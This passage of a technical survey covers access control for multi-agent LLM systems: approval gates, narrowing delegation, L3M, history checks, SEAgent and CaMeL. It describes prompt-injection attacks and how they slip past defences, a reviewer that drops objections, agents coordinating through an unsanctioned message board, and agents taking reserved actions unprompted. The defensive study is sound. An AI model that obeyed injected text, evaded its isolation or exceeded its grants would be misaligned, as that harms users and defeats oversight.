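Like Snyder's conspiracy, the effective cut counts the parties that must act, after allowing for what each can reach. But the take-grant model tracks transfers of rights, not instructions. If P writes V's instructions but has no take right over V, V must act to pass on its permission, so Snyder's count is two. The effective cut treats V's action as P's, so its count is one. Snyder's definition of theft does recognise that someone might help unwittingly, since it bars the owner of a right from granting it away but allows the thief to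 trick the owner into helping in other ways.

Snyder left open how to identify the conspirators afterwards, since they might have removed the rights that connected them. Bishop (1996) studied a related problem in *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, calculating how many actors are needed to share information and using the result to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft on a network. An auditor investigating a payroll change would face Snyder's problem if the planner had created O, used it and deleted it. The log therefore needs to record who created and configured each signer, as well as who signed.

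### How models responded to invalid approvals

Zhu and colleagues tested their model with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super 120B and Llama 4 Maverick, though not every experiment used all four. The tasks were synthetic, with simulated signers. Each task had one version in which a claim such as "the expense is approved" was true and another in which it was false. The executor normally saw the same text in both. It could request the protected action, take a safer step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing.

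In one experiment, each model faced 240 cases in which the claim was false and the proof was invalid:

| Model | Requested the action | Action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column are expected, because the researchers programmed the gate to reject invalid proofs and gave the executors no way to bypass it. The requests are more informative, because they show that more than half of these actions would have gone ahead if the tool had relied on Nemotron or Llama to recognise a bad approval. A company that measured only completed actions would have seen no difference between these models and Claude.

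The gate refused 257 requests. After each refusal, the researchers showed the model the true state of the record, and the model chose the safer step every time. This shows that the models could recover once they had the facts, but not that they would have looked for them on their own.

Another experiment tested ten kinds of defect in a proof, and the gate rejected every defective proof. Only one defect, the reuse of an outdated proof, made at least three models much less likely to request the action. The request rate fell by 73 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 40 for Claude and 33 for Nemotron, but only 3 for Llama. Models can't detect a forged signature that looks normal in their text, although they can read an old date.

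### Signatures increase trust, not accuracy

Authenticated approvals made some models more likely to act. A 24-task experiment compared unsigned claims with claims from an authenticated source with delegated authority. When the claim was false, Claude requested the action 33 to 42 percentage points more often with authenticated claims than with unsigned ones, and Nemotron 33 to 38 points more often. The rates rose by similar amounts when the claim was true. The gap between true and false claims stayed within about 4 points, or one task in 24.

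The models saw identical text for true and false claims, so they could not tell them apart. The finding is therefore about the models' reliance on authenticated approvals, which made them act more often but gave them no evidence about the claim. Because the experiment combined a verified identity with delegated authority, it cannot show which of the two mattered.

A later experiment with 60 tasks tested identity labels that gave no authority, with inconsistent results. Claude never requested the action, and Llama requested it for 98.3% of false claims with or without a verified identity. Adding the verified identity reduced Nemotron's rate for false claims from 50% to zero, but its rate for true claims also fell to zero. Irrelevant metadata in the same format raised Nemotron's rate to 83.3% for both true and false claims, so its response to the identity label may have had little to do with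 identity.

The route a message took mattered little when its final wording stayed the same. Across 120 tasks, none of 27 route comparisons met the study's threshold for a large effect, a difference of at least 10 points with a confidence interval that excluded zero. When intermediate agents could rewrite the message, one route comparison showed 33 points fewer false-claim actions for GPT-5.4 and 17 fewer for Claude, but 7 more for Llama. No large effect held across three models. As in MASDRIFT, what happens to a message along the way may matter more than its route, but this experiment changed both at once.

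### The authority cut in practice

Zhu and colleagues also varied the signing rule and the number of compromised signers. Only Claude and Nemotron passed the validity checks for this experiment. The table shows how often each requested the action when the claim was false:

| Model and signing rule | Authority cut | No signers compromised | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, one signer | 1 | 0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
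| Claude, two required signers | 2 | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude, any two of three | 2 | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Nemotron, one signer | 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Nemotron, two required signers | 2 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron, any two of three | 2 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Claude requested the action only when enough signers were compromised to produce a valid proof, but Nemotron often requested it when no valid proof was possible. The authority cut limits which proofs an attacker can construct but does not predict what an agent will request.

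Claude's 3.3% under the two-of-three rule is weak evidence of caution, because it also used the protected action in only 0.8% of cases where the claim was true. An executor that acted this rarely would leave almost every approved expense unpaid. Zhu and colleagues describe this inaction as a possible drawback of the quorum. Claude acted far more often under the rule with two required signers, so the cut in authority alone cannot explain the inaction.

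An 80-task experiment with Llama gave a cleaner result. Llama neither requested nor completed any action based on a false claim until the attacker had enough signers to reach the authority cut, and then it requested and completed every one. It also completed every action based on a true claim.

This experiment is weak evidence about how agents behave. The researchers excluded Claude and Nemotron, which gave correctly formatted answers in the pilot but failed checks on their behaviour. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these checks could exclude cautious models. Llama had a perfect record below the cut, but elsewhere it acted on nearly all unsigned claims in one experiment and requested over half of the actions with invalid proofs in another. The result shows that the signing rules worked as designed with one selected model. The researchers also tried to test messages, approvals and execution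 together, but discarded the results because intermediate agents produced incorrectly formatted messages.

### Valid approvals of false claims

The Llama experiment also shows the limit of any signature check. When the attacker controlled enough signers, every false claim came with a valid proof, and the gate let every action through. The gate had no independent way to check whether the company had approved the expense.

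A valid approval can rest on a false claim even if nobody has compromised a signer. V and O might read the same forged tax notice and sign in good faith. Their effective cut could be 2, because no one controls both, while the measure in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* would be 1, because they share a source. That paper proposes a controller that checks for shared sources when it chooses the reviewers, then checks the evidence they actually relied on before the action goes ahead. Separate models may also make the same mistake from different sources, which neither measure would necessarily reveal.

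A claim can also become false after the signers approve it. Fresh checks only the age of the approval, so if the tax office corrects its notice ten minutes after V and O sign, their approval may remain valid for another twenty minutes. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining authenticated sources, approvals limited to a specific action, and an independent check of the facts, but they did not test that combination. For the payroll repair, the independent check could compare the proposed codes with the tax office's current list just before the executor writes them.

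## Separate identities and permissions that can only narrow

The effective cut means little unless the gate can tell the parties apart, which requires each party to have its own credential. If the company runs the planner, verifier and executor of its payroll repairs under one service account (an account for a program instead of a person), every proposal and approval comes from the same principal. The gate then can't identify and reject an approval signed by the proposer.

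The shared account also needs every permission that any of the three roles needs. The planner should only read payroll data, but it can now write to the tax-code table. Its instructions may forbid this, but the database enforces only the account's permissions. The log records only that the service account made a change. If someone hijacks the planner and the company cancels its credential, the verifier and executor stop working too.

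An agent can have its own identity without holding any passwords. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes systems in which an intermediary keeps the credentials for outside services and makes requests for the agents. A hijacked agent then has no password to copy. But because the services receive requests only from the intermediary, it must identify each agent and check its permissions. If it forwards every request without these checks, the agents are in effect sharing one account again.

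The company must also decide how much authority each agent gets. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that an agent that inherits all the authority of the person who started the work has far more than its task requires, while an agent limited to its own service account's permissions may have too few to finish. The usual compromise is for each agent to pass on part of its authority.

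### What agent frameworks do by default

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) tested what happens when agents pass on all their permissions. They work for VotalAI, which sells security software for agents. In their model of common practice, the main agent has a bearer credential, which works for whoever presents it. The agent passes this credential unchanged to its sub-agents and tools, and uses its own reasoning to decide which actions to allow.

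All four attacks tried on this arrangement succeeded. In the first, planted text led an agent to misuse its authority. In the second, an attacker replayed a stolen credential. In the third, an agent gained permissions beyond its task, and in the fourth, a compromised sub-agent used all the permissions it had inherited.

Dantuluri and Sundi then drew up eight requirements for delegation. Authority must trace back to a person, narrow at each handoff and expire quickly. A credential must work only for the program that received it, and the keys behind it must change regularly. Cancelling a credential must take effect everywhere, and any tampering with the log must be detectable. Software outside the model must make every access decision.

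LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three toolkits for building agents, met none of these requirements by default. None is presented as a way to control access, so developers must add the controls themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, did better. Its tokens expire, and each works only on the server named in it, but nothing narrows their permissions when one agent delegates to another.

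The researchers based their ratings of LangGraph on running it with a scripted agent, but they rated CrewAI and AutoGen only by inspecting their code, and MCP only by reading its specification. Their two ratings of MCP differ on key changes, cancellation and logging.

Existing standards cover parts of the problem. OAuth 2.1 is a common way to let a program act for a user. Token Exchange, an extension of OAuth, swaps one token for another that records who is acting for whom. SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity. Macaroons are tokens to which any holder can add restrictions, but from which nobody can remove them. Dantuluri and Sundi rate them as follows:

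| Standard | Traces authority to a person | Can only narrow | Useless to a thief | Expires quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.1 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Token Exchange | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| SPIFFE | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Macaroons | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Their own program, a broker of about 160 lines, combines these features. It checks every tool call and, at each handoff, issues a narrower token tied to the receiving agent's identity. The broker blocked all four attacks and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens.

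They also simulated a company with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 with the shared credential, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker. The 1.5 is the average size of the jobs the researchers assigned, so it confirms that the broker enforced its limits but does not show how narrow real jobs can be. They did not use a live model. A stolen token still worked if the thief could present the victim's identity, so the protection from separate credentials depends on how reliably the system identifies each program.

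### Delegation step by step

Suppose the payroll maintenance agent can read the error logs and the payroll table and is allowed to start other agents. It wants a helper to search the logs. In a system where permissions can only narrow, delegation works like this:

1. The maintenance agent asks the runtime, the software that starts and supervises agents, for a child with a particular list of permissions.
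2. The runtime looks up the maintenance agent's grant in its own records, ignoring anything the agent says about its permissions.
3. It compares the request with that grant item by item, including the actions, the data and any spending limit.
4. If every item falls within the grant, the runtime creates the child with its own credential and records its parent and its permissions.
5. If any item goes further, the runtime refuses the request.

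The maintenance agent can have a helper that reads the logs, but not one that writes to the tax-code table, even if the agent claims that the payroll department has agreed.

A runtime could also trim an excessive request. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, an independent researcher's proposal, does this with a scope S = (R, A, D, X). R is the set of resources an agent may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the combinations of actions it must not perform. The system combines the parent's scope with the scope set for the child's role:

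S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The child receives only the permissions that appear in both scopes, but it inherits every prohibition that appears in either. Trimming permissions this way lets the work continue, though the child may discover halfway through that it lacks one it needs. Refusing the request instead exposes the mismatch before the child starts.

Muruaga also gives each resource a damage score and each agent a damage budget. An agent can reach a resource only if the resource is in its scope and the resource's damage score fits within the agent's remaining budget. Muruaga proves that a child can never reach anything its parent could not, because the child's scope is no larger than the parent's and the child inherits the damage already charged to the parent, so its remaining budget is no larger. Without that inheritance, a parent that had used up its budget could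 create a child with a full one. The proof covers only what an agent can reach with its own permissions, and the agent might still persuade a more privileged agent to act for it.

When permissions can only narrow, a planner without permission to sign approvals can't create a child that has it, which prevents one form of chained self-approval. But if one orchestrator creates both the planner and the verifier, it must hold both roles' permissions to pass them on, so the effective cut is still 1. The verifier should therefore get its permissions from a source the orchestrator doesn't control.

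Permissions must also end when the work does. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends checking authority again at every privileged action, especially after a delay, a retry or a handoff. It also warns that sub-agents can keep running unseen after someone shuts down the agent that started them. Cancelling permissions is harder when several agents share a helper agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that lets the helper keep its access as long as at least one independent line of authorisation remains.

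### L3M

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) at Amazon applied narrowing to whole trees of agents. L3M, which they released in September 2026, is a harness (the program around a model that carries out its requests). They wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language in which developers can also state theorems about their code and have a computer check the proofs.

A person writes the first agent's grant, and every other agent descends from that agent. L3M keeps the grants in Git, a system that tracks changes to files, along with a ledger of which agents exist and who created them. Agents have no ordinary way to write to the grants or the ledger. When an agent starts, the harness creates a token, which is a capability like Hardy's, for each permission in its grant. A file token lists the directories the agent may use, and a network token lists the hosts it may contact.

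Every tool that accesses files or the network requires a matching token, and the harness doesn't offer the model any such tool without one. A prompt injection can change the tool calls a model makes, but it can't change the tokens.

When an agent asks to create a child agent, the harness reads the parent's grant from the ledger and refuses any request that exceeds it. Permission to create children has three levels: none, only children that end with the call that started them, or lasting children. A parent also lends each child part of its own allowance of model calls and can't lend more than it has left.

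No agent can issue a grant to itself. Eisenach and colleagues also prove that every descendant's grant stays within the grant at the root of its tree, with three exceptions:

- Each agent has its own branches, which are separate lines of work in Git, and its own permissions to send mail. It can share these with its children although the root's grant doesn't list them. The theorem therefore adds every ancestor's branches and mail permissions to the root's grant. Without this addition it would be false even for the root's own children.
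- An agent's grant can change after it starts. The harness compares the new grant with that of whoever issues it, who may be a grandparent. A worker can therefore end up with a permission that its parent lacks.
- A person can issue any grant at all, and the theorem does not cover a ledger that contains such a change.

Under the second exception, if a payroll worker's grandparent has write access, an auditor cannot tell what the worker may do by reading only the parent's grant.

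### Writing, approving and running code

An agent that writes a program and then runs it both proposes an action and carries it out. L3M separates these steps. For example, when an agent edits a Makefile, a file of commands for building software, only a person can approve it. The approval covers the file's exact bytes, so any later edit cancels it. The harness then runs the approved commands, and the model cannot add to them.

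Eisenach and colleagues also describe dividing a build between two agents, a builder and a runner. The builder first downloads public components, with access to the network but not to the company's source code. It then compiles the source code with the network switched off. The runner runs the finished program, also without a network. It can't change the program and can write only to a new output directory.

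A prompt injection that reaches the builder can make it write a malicious program, but the builder has no permission to run it. The parent that the builder and runner share passes the program to the runner, so the runner's safety depends partly on the parent. Compiling also runs some code, so the build needs a sandbox, an environment that confines a program.

L3M never lets an agent grant itself permissions, and it always requires a person to approve a Makefile. Separating the builder from the runner is optional. L3M also allows a person to give a single agent both private source code and unrestricted network access.

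### A reviewer without tools

In L3M, an action is "tame" and needs no review if the harness can undo it or a token limits its reach. Editing a file is tame because the harness keeps the old version. Sending data to an approved host can't be undone, but it is tame because a token limits its reach. A shell command can run almost any program and meets neither condition, so a second model reviews it by default.

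The reviewer reads the proposed call and the agent's reason for it, then labels the call "safe" or "wild". It may also suggest a safe alternative. It has no tools, and the harness ignores any tool request in its reply. The proposing agent can then go ahead with a safe call, choose another method or give up. To go ahead with a call labelled wild, it sends a defence, and the reviewer usually gets one more turn. If they still disagree, a person decides. In unattended sessions, the harness rejects the call instead, unless the company has chosen otherwise.

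The reviewer has no tools, so it can't carry out what it approves. But it is less independent than a verifier needs to be, because it can't look up facts and depends on the proposer's account of why the action is necessary. Unless the company has configured a smaller model as the reviewer, the same model also both proposes and reviews the action. Eisenach and colleagues treat review as an extra layer of defence and rely on the tokens to enforce the limits.

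### Proofs, assumptions and the open shell

Each theorem in L3M covers a particular check, such as the comparison between a child's grant and its parent's, and none covers the whole system. The checks also depend on software that the team did not prove correct, including the Lean compiler, six small C files, Linux and Git. Automated checks on L3M's source code prevent anyone from forging a token, but the team has not proved that these checks always work. The theorems also can't correct a first grant that a person has made too broad.

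The guarantee does not hold for an agent with an unsandboxed shell. L3M's ordinary shell runs in a sandbox without a network, but a permission called "wild" gives an agent a shell with no sandbox. That agent can change its own grant or the ledger with a single command. Only the reviewer can stop it, and the company can switch review off. The ban on self-granting still applies to requests that go through the harness, but the shell bypasses the harness, so L3M no longer has complete mediation.

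*Agenra* (2026), another system with machine-checked proofs, has a similar weakness. It checks an agent's tool calls against rules and past actions, and the agent can't change the rules or issue approvals through its interface. But the barrier sits inside a running Python program and does not confine arbitrary Python code, so an agent that can run its own code there could reach the component meant to restrain it.

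### The cost on 37 tasks

Eisenach and colleagues measured how much these limits hindered agents on 37 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. Every setup used the model Claude Opus 5 and made three attempts at each task. For comparison, they ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with its permission checks switched off.

| Setup | Success within three attempts | Model calls per successful attempt |
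|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% | 53 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53 |
| L3M with a shell and review, disputed calls approved | 40.5% | 101 |
| L3M with a shell and review, disputed calls rejected | 43.2% | 107 |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 53 |

Without a shell, L3M solved about two thirds as many tasks. The number of successful attempts fell further, from 34 to 18, so the agent also solved tasks less reliably. Without the restricted tools that the agents wrote for themselves, the success rate would have been 24.3% instead of 27.0%.

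L3M also trailed Claude Code when it had a shell. The team had not tuned L3M's instructions or tools, and Claude Code's shell could reach the network, so that gap does not measure how much narrower permissions hurt performance. Comparing L3M with and without a shell is fairer, but the results differed by about five tasks.

Review made no clear difference to the success rate, but it added about 2.6 model calls and a median of 8.6 seconds to each reviewed call. About 90% of reviewed calls were judged safe. In 6%, the agent switched to a tame tool, and in 2% it withdrew the call. Only 2.4% reached a stalemate that a person would have to settle.

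The reviewer objected to about a third of the calls. When the agent defended its choice, the reviewer dropped its objection about nine times in ten. The objections may have been false alarms, or the reviewer may have dropped valid ones too easily. These were ordinary tasks with no planted attacks, so the results don't show which explanation is right. Before relying on such a reviewer, a company would need to test it on harmful calls defended with plausible excuses.

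### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Suppose the payroll agent may read salaries and email a software vendor for technical help. Both permissions are reasonable, but together they let the agent send the vendor everyone's salary. Sending them wouldn't exceed the agent's permissions, so narrowing doesn't prevent the leak unless someone removes one of the two. A gate that checks each action separately will allow both the read and the email.

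An agent can reveal forbidden information without copying a file. In an example from *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), a user's permission requires that an agent's disclosures not depend on why a calendar slot is busy. An agent that offered to move ordinary meetings but never confidential interviews would break this rule, because its offers would reveal which slots held interviews even if it never mentioned them.

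The gate needs a history to catch such combinations, as it does for dynamic separation. Muruaga records which types of action have already taken place in a session (one run of a task), rather than who performed each step. The list of forbidden combinations might pair "read confidential data" with "send outside the company". Once the session includes the first, a gateway outside the model refuses the second.

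The history covers every agent in the session, so an agent can't get around the rule by reading the salaries itself and having a sub-agent send them. The list can also include longer sequences, such as reading a document, copying it to another file and then sending it to a colleague.

Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can produce a forbidden result under three conditions. Every such result must require both actions in at least one pair on the list, the list must stay fixed during the session, and the gateway must consider requests one at a time. When the second action of a pair arrives, the first is already in the history, so the gateway refuses the second. If the gateway considered both at once, it could approve each before the other entered the history. The proof has not been machine-checked.

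The hardest condition to meet is a complete list. Some legitimate tasks also need a forbidden pair, as when a user asks an agent to read a confidential report and email it to an outside lawyer. The company can lift the restriction for that session before it begins, but then the history no longer prevents the agent from sending the report to someone else.

### How well checking the history works

Muruaga tested the system on InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. The system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but when Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of them succeeded. Another 510 attacks needed only one harmful action, and 60.4% of these succeeded even with the full list because the agent had permission to take that action.

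A second test used AgentDojo, which simulates office work, banking, travel booking and workplace chat. Muruaga imitated a hijacked agent by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one.

| Type of attack | Success without protection | Success with protection |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
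| Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Most of the improvement in the first row came from the history check. In the other two rows, it came mainly from a separate check that each action fits the session's declared purpose. Of the 609 attacks, 18 succeeded. In 14 of these, the harmful action was the same type as one the task required, such as creating a calendar event. The other four exploited a pair missing from the list.

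Across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, the gateway reduced the share of tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points when it refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. In banking, the completion rate fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without the simulated approver and to 58.8% with it.

These results don't show that a history is better than careful rules for individual calls. Muruaga also tested Progent with handwritten rules. Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy, blocked every attack in the settings compared, and agents completed about as many tasks.

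Muruaga then designed 24 attacks for an attacker who knew how the system worked, and the system blocked 23 of them. The attack that succeeded read the data in one session and sent it in another. The payroll agent could do the same by saving the salaries in a file on Monday and emailing them on Tuesday, when the history would be empty.

### Following information between agents

A list of forbidden pairs can block harmless actions. If the payroll agent reads a salary in the morning, it may be unable to email the vendor about a broken printer in the afternoon, even though the message contains nothing about pay. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system that tracks where information could have travelled. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies regardless of what individual agents decide.

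SEAgent builds a graph of users, agents, tools and databases, adding an arrow whenever information passes from one to another. Labels show whether a source is trustworthy, whether its data is private and how sensitive a tool is. Before an agent uses a tool, SEAgent checks the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool labeled above low sensitivity, however many agents lie between them.

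Ji and colleagues demonstrate this rule in a smart home. A web-search agent from an unknown developer contains a hidden instruction to have the front door unlocked before every search. It can't operate the lock, so it asks the trusted lock agent, which can. This makes the lock agent a confused deputy, and a check of the lock agent's permission would let the request through. SEAgent refuses the request because the path to the lock began with an unverified agent.

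SEAgent stopped every attack in AgentDojo, where 39.1% had succeeded against an unprotected agent, and every attack in an extended version of InjecAgent. In a separate test of harmless tasks, it blocked none that needed one or two tools and 5.1% of those that needed three or more.

There is much less evidence for teams of agents. The smart home is a single worked example. When Ji and colleagues measured speed and task success with several agents, they left out the labels and the policy, so nobody knows how often SEAgent would block legitimate teamwork.

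SEAgent also allows any action that no rule forbids, whereas the payroll gate blocks any action without a valid approval. A user who receives a warning can permanently allow the same pattern, which gradually weakens the policy. Ji and colleagues also assume that agents overstep only when an outsider's text prompts them to. The agents in MASDRIFT took reserved actions without any such text, and SEAgent's basic rules would not necessarily stop those actions.

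### Separate memory, files and messages

A graph or history can cover only the routes that the system records. Two agents with separate credentials may still share a folder or memory store. The planner could save the note "tax rates checked" there, and the verifier might later mistake it for a record of its own work.

SEAgent gives each agent a separate memory. It clears the agent's working text after every exchange with the user and later brings back only the entries relevant to the next request. Each entry keeps a record of where it came from, so SEAgent can restore the old connections in the graph. Text from an untrusted website therefore stays untrusted when an agent recalls it. Carrying these records across sessions would also help with the attack that Muruaga's system missed.

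L3M gives each agent its own working copy of the files, on a branch that other agents need permission to write to. By default, an agent can send mail to its ancestors and descendants but not to its siblings. The harness fills in the sender's name, so a planner can't sign a message as the verifier. It also stores each message on a single line, which stops a sender from hiding a second, forged message inside the first. These rules prevent impersonation, but a planner allowed to message the verifier can still try to persuade it.

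Complete isolation is impossible when agents have to work together, but a company can limit how much passes between them. Eisenach and colleagues describe a private agent that can read a project's source code but has no network, and a researcher agent that can search the web but can't read the code. The private agent sends the researcher a question of fixed length, k bytes. Let S be the source code, E everything the researcher sends out, and Z the information that was already public. The leak then satisfies

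I(S; E | Z) ≤ 8k bits,

where I measures how much E reveals about S once Z is known. A 100-byte question can therefore leak at most 800 bits, however many searches the researcher makes. The bound fails if the agents have any other way to communicate, including a shared file or the timing of their messages. L3M doesn't enforce it, and closing every other route is difficult in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

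The same method can limit what a stranger's text does to an agent with real authority. The payroll planner could have a small program pass the error log to a temporary agent with no access to files or the network, rather than read the log itself. The program asks whether the failure involves outdated tax codes and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear". An instruction hidden in the log might hijack the temporary agent, but it could only change which of the three words reaches the planner. Each answer carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. A wrong "yes" could still start an unnecessary repair, and the hidden instruction's influence grows with every question the planner asks about the same log.

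## The planner: proposing actions without the power to carry them out

A planner produces a proposal from the user's request, the policy that limits the task and a list of available operations. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) points out that it may need no tools to do this, or only tools for looking up what the executors can do. If the payroll planner has no credential for the database, an attacker who hijacks it can produce a bad proposal but can't change a record.

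### What a proposal contains

A planner could write "fix the broken tax codes", but a gate can't check a sentence like that. A typed proposal has named fields, and each field accepts only one kind of value. In an example from Del Rosario and colleagues, the fields are the task, the agent that will do it, the agent's role and the tools it needs. Software rejects any tool that the role does not allow. The payroll repair needs more detail, and its proposal might look like this:

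| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Operation | Update tax code |
| Target | Tax-code table, records 2041, 2077 and 2113 |
| Arguments | Replace "L1257" with "1257L" in each record |
| Reason | Nightly payroll job failed because of an outdated code format |
| Duration | 30 minutes from approval |

The operation comes from a fixed list, so the planner can't propose an arbitrary database command. The duration limits how long the executor holds write access. The reason is the only free-text field.

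*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows why a proposal should include the exact arguments of the tool call. Alice's assistant reads an email and sends a reply after she approves it. If her approval covers the next use of the "send" tool, whatever the message, an instruction in the email can make the assistant send her private data instead. That message uses up the approval, so the reply she approved never goes out.

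If she approves the exact text, the assistant can send nothing else. A tiny leak remains if the private data happens to match the approved reply, because the hijacked message then goes out one step early and an attacker who times the messages could learn of the match.

### Planning before reading

Many agents choose one action at a time, reading each result before choosing the next, so text in any result can change what they do. Under plan-then-execute, the planner writes all the steps before any tool returns text from outside.

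Del Rosario and colleagues describe a plan to find a company report on the web, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. A hidden instruction on the web page can't add a step, because the planner has already finished. It can still change the summary, so the chief executive might receive a phishing message. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) adds that a fixed plan doesn't protect against an injection in the user's own request, which the planner reads.

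The system must also hold the executor to the plan. *PlanGuard* (2026) lets an ordinary agent do the work but captures each action it attempts and compares it with a list from a separate planner. That planner sees only the user's instruction and the tool definitions. A second check handles mismatches, since the agent may write "lastweek" where the planner wrote "last_week".

Dongol gave a computer-checked proof of a stronger result. The proof compares a real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if it reveals nothing about the user's data to an attacker that the reference agent would not also reveal. This holds if the system removes every tool that an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never restores those tools. Removing them after the read leaves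 a gap in which the agent can obey the injection.

The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the model's decision to obey does not depend on a secret. It covers leaks but not damage, such as deleting a file. It also does not measure usefulness, since a system that refuses every action passes the test. An agent that had lost the "send" tool could not reply to an email it had read.

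The payroll repair starts with a failed job, and the planner would need to read an error log to learn the cause before it could plan. It could instead consult a temporary agent that answers only "yes", "no" or "unclear", as described above. Alternatively, a person could write a standing request to correct outdated tax codes whenever those codes stop the job, so that reading the log becomes a step in the plan.

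### CaMeL

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is the best-known system that works this way. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025, building on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent into two models. A privileged model plans from trusted input, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands call this split a "separation of duty".

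Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable. The privileged model never sees it.
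4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it, and passes the tags on to anything computed from that value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. For example, a policy might forbid emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

For the payroll repair, the program could have the quarantined model extract the record numbers from the error log. The program could then look up the correct codes in the tax office's list and submit a proposal. An instruction hidden in the log could change the extracted record numbers but could not add a step that raises a salary. A policy could also require the new codes to come from the tax office's list.

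CaMeL separates planning from reading, but it has no independent verifier for the plan. The interpreter runs whatever program the privileged model writes, as long as each call satisfies the policies. A payroll system would still need someone else to approve the plan.

The tags can also miss a leak. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that change. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program changes it under a secret condition, so "rich" stays public even though it reveals that the balance is high. The program can then send an email that depends on its value.

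### The cost of a fixed plan

The original tests used AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL was much more secure in them than simpler defences, such as marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it, and cost comparatively little in completed tasks. Later tests by other teams also found very few successful attacks, but the costs were higher:

- *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw, the rival system that the paper presents, completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison.
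- *MetaPermit* (2026) ran CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7. Much of the protection came from runs that left the user's task unfinished. There were 5,581 such runs in which the attack also failed, and 84% of them made two tool calls or fewer before stopping.
- Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Their own agent, which always enforces its checks, did about as well as CaMeL without them and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

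An agent that stops early is hard to hijack, so a low rate of successful attacks is meaningful only alongside the task completion rate. Some of the loss in task completion may come from the model. The MetaPermit paper describes its figures as out-of-the-box performance, and a model that struggles to write a valid program will fail even if the design is sound.

The best evidence on newer models comes from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who tested five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment. They switched off CaMeL's policies, so the results isolate the effect of separating planning from reading. Task completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Across their benchmarks, most failures came from committing to a plan too early, for example when the need for another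 step became clear only after a tool returned its result.

A planner can write branches for such surprises, but the number of branches grows quickly. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. The adapted system's plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) identifies the same difficulty on websites, where many actions appear only after earlier clicks.

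Branches also let an attacker choose which part of the plan the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues did this without adding anything to the plan, by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan already had a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

### Instructions that pass between planners

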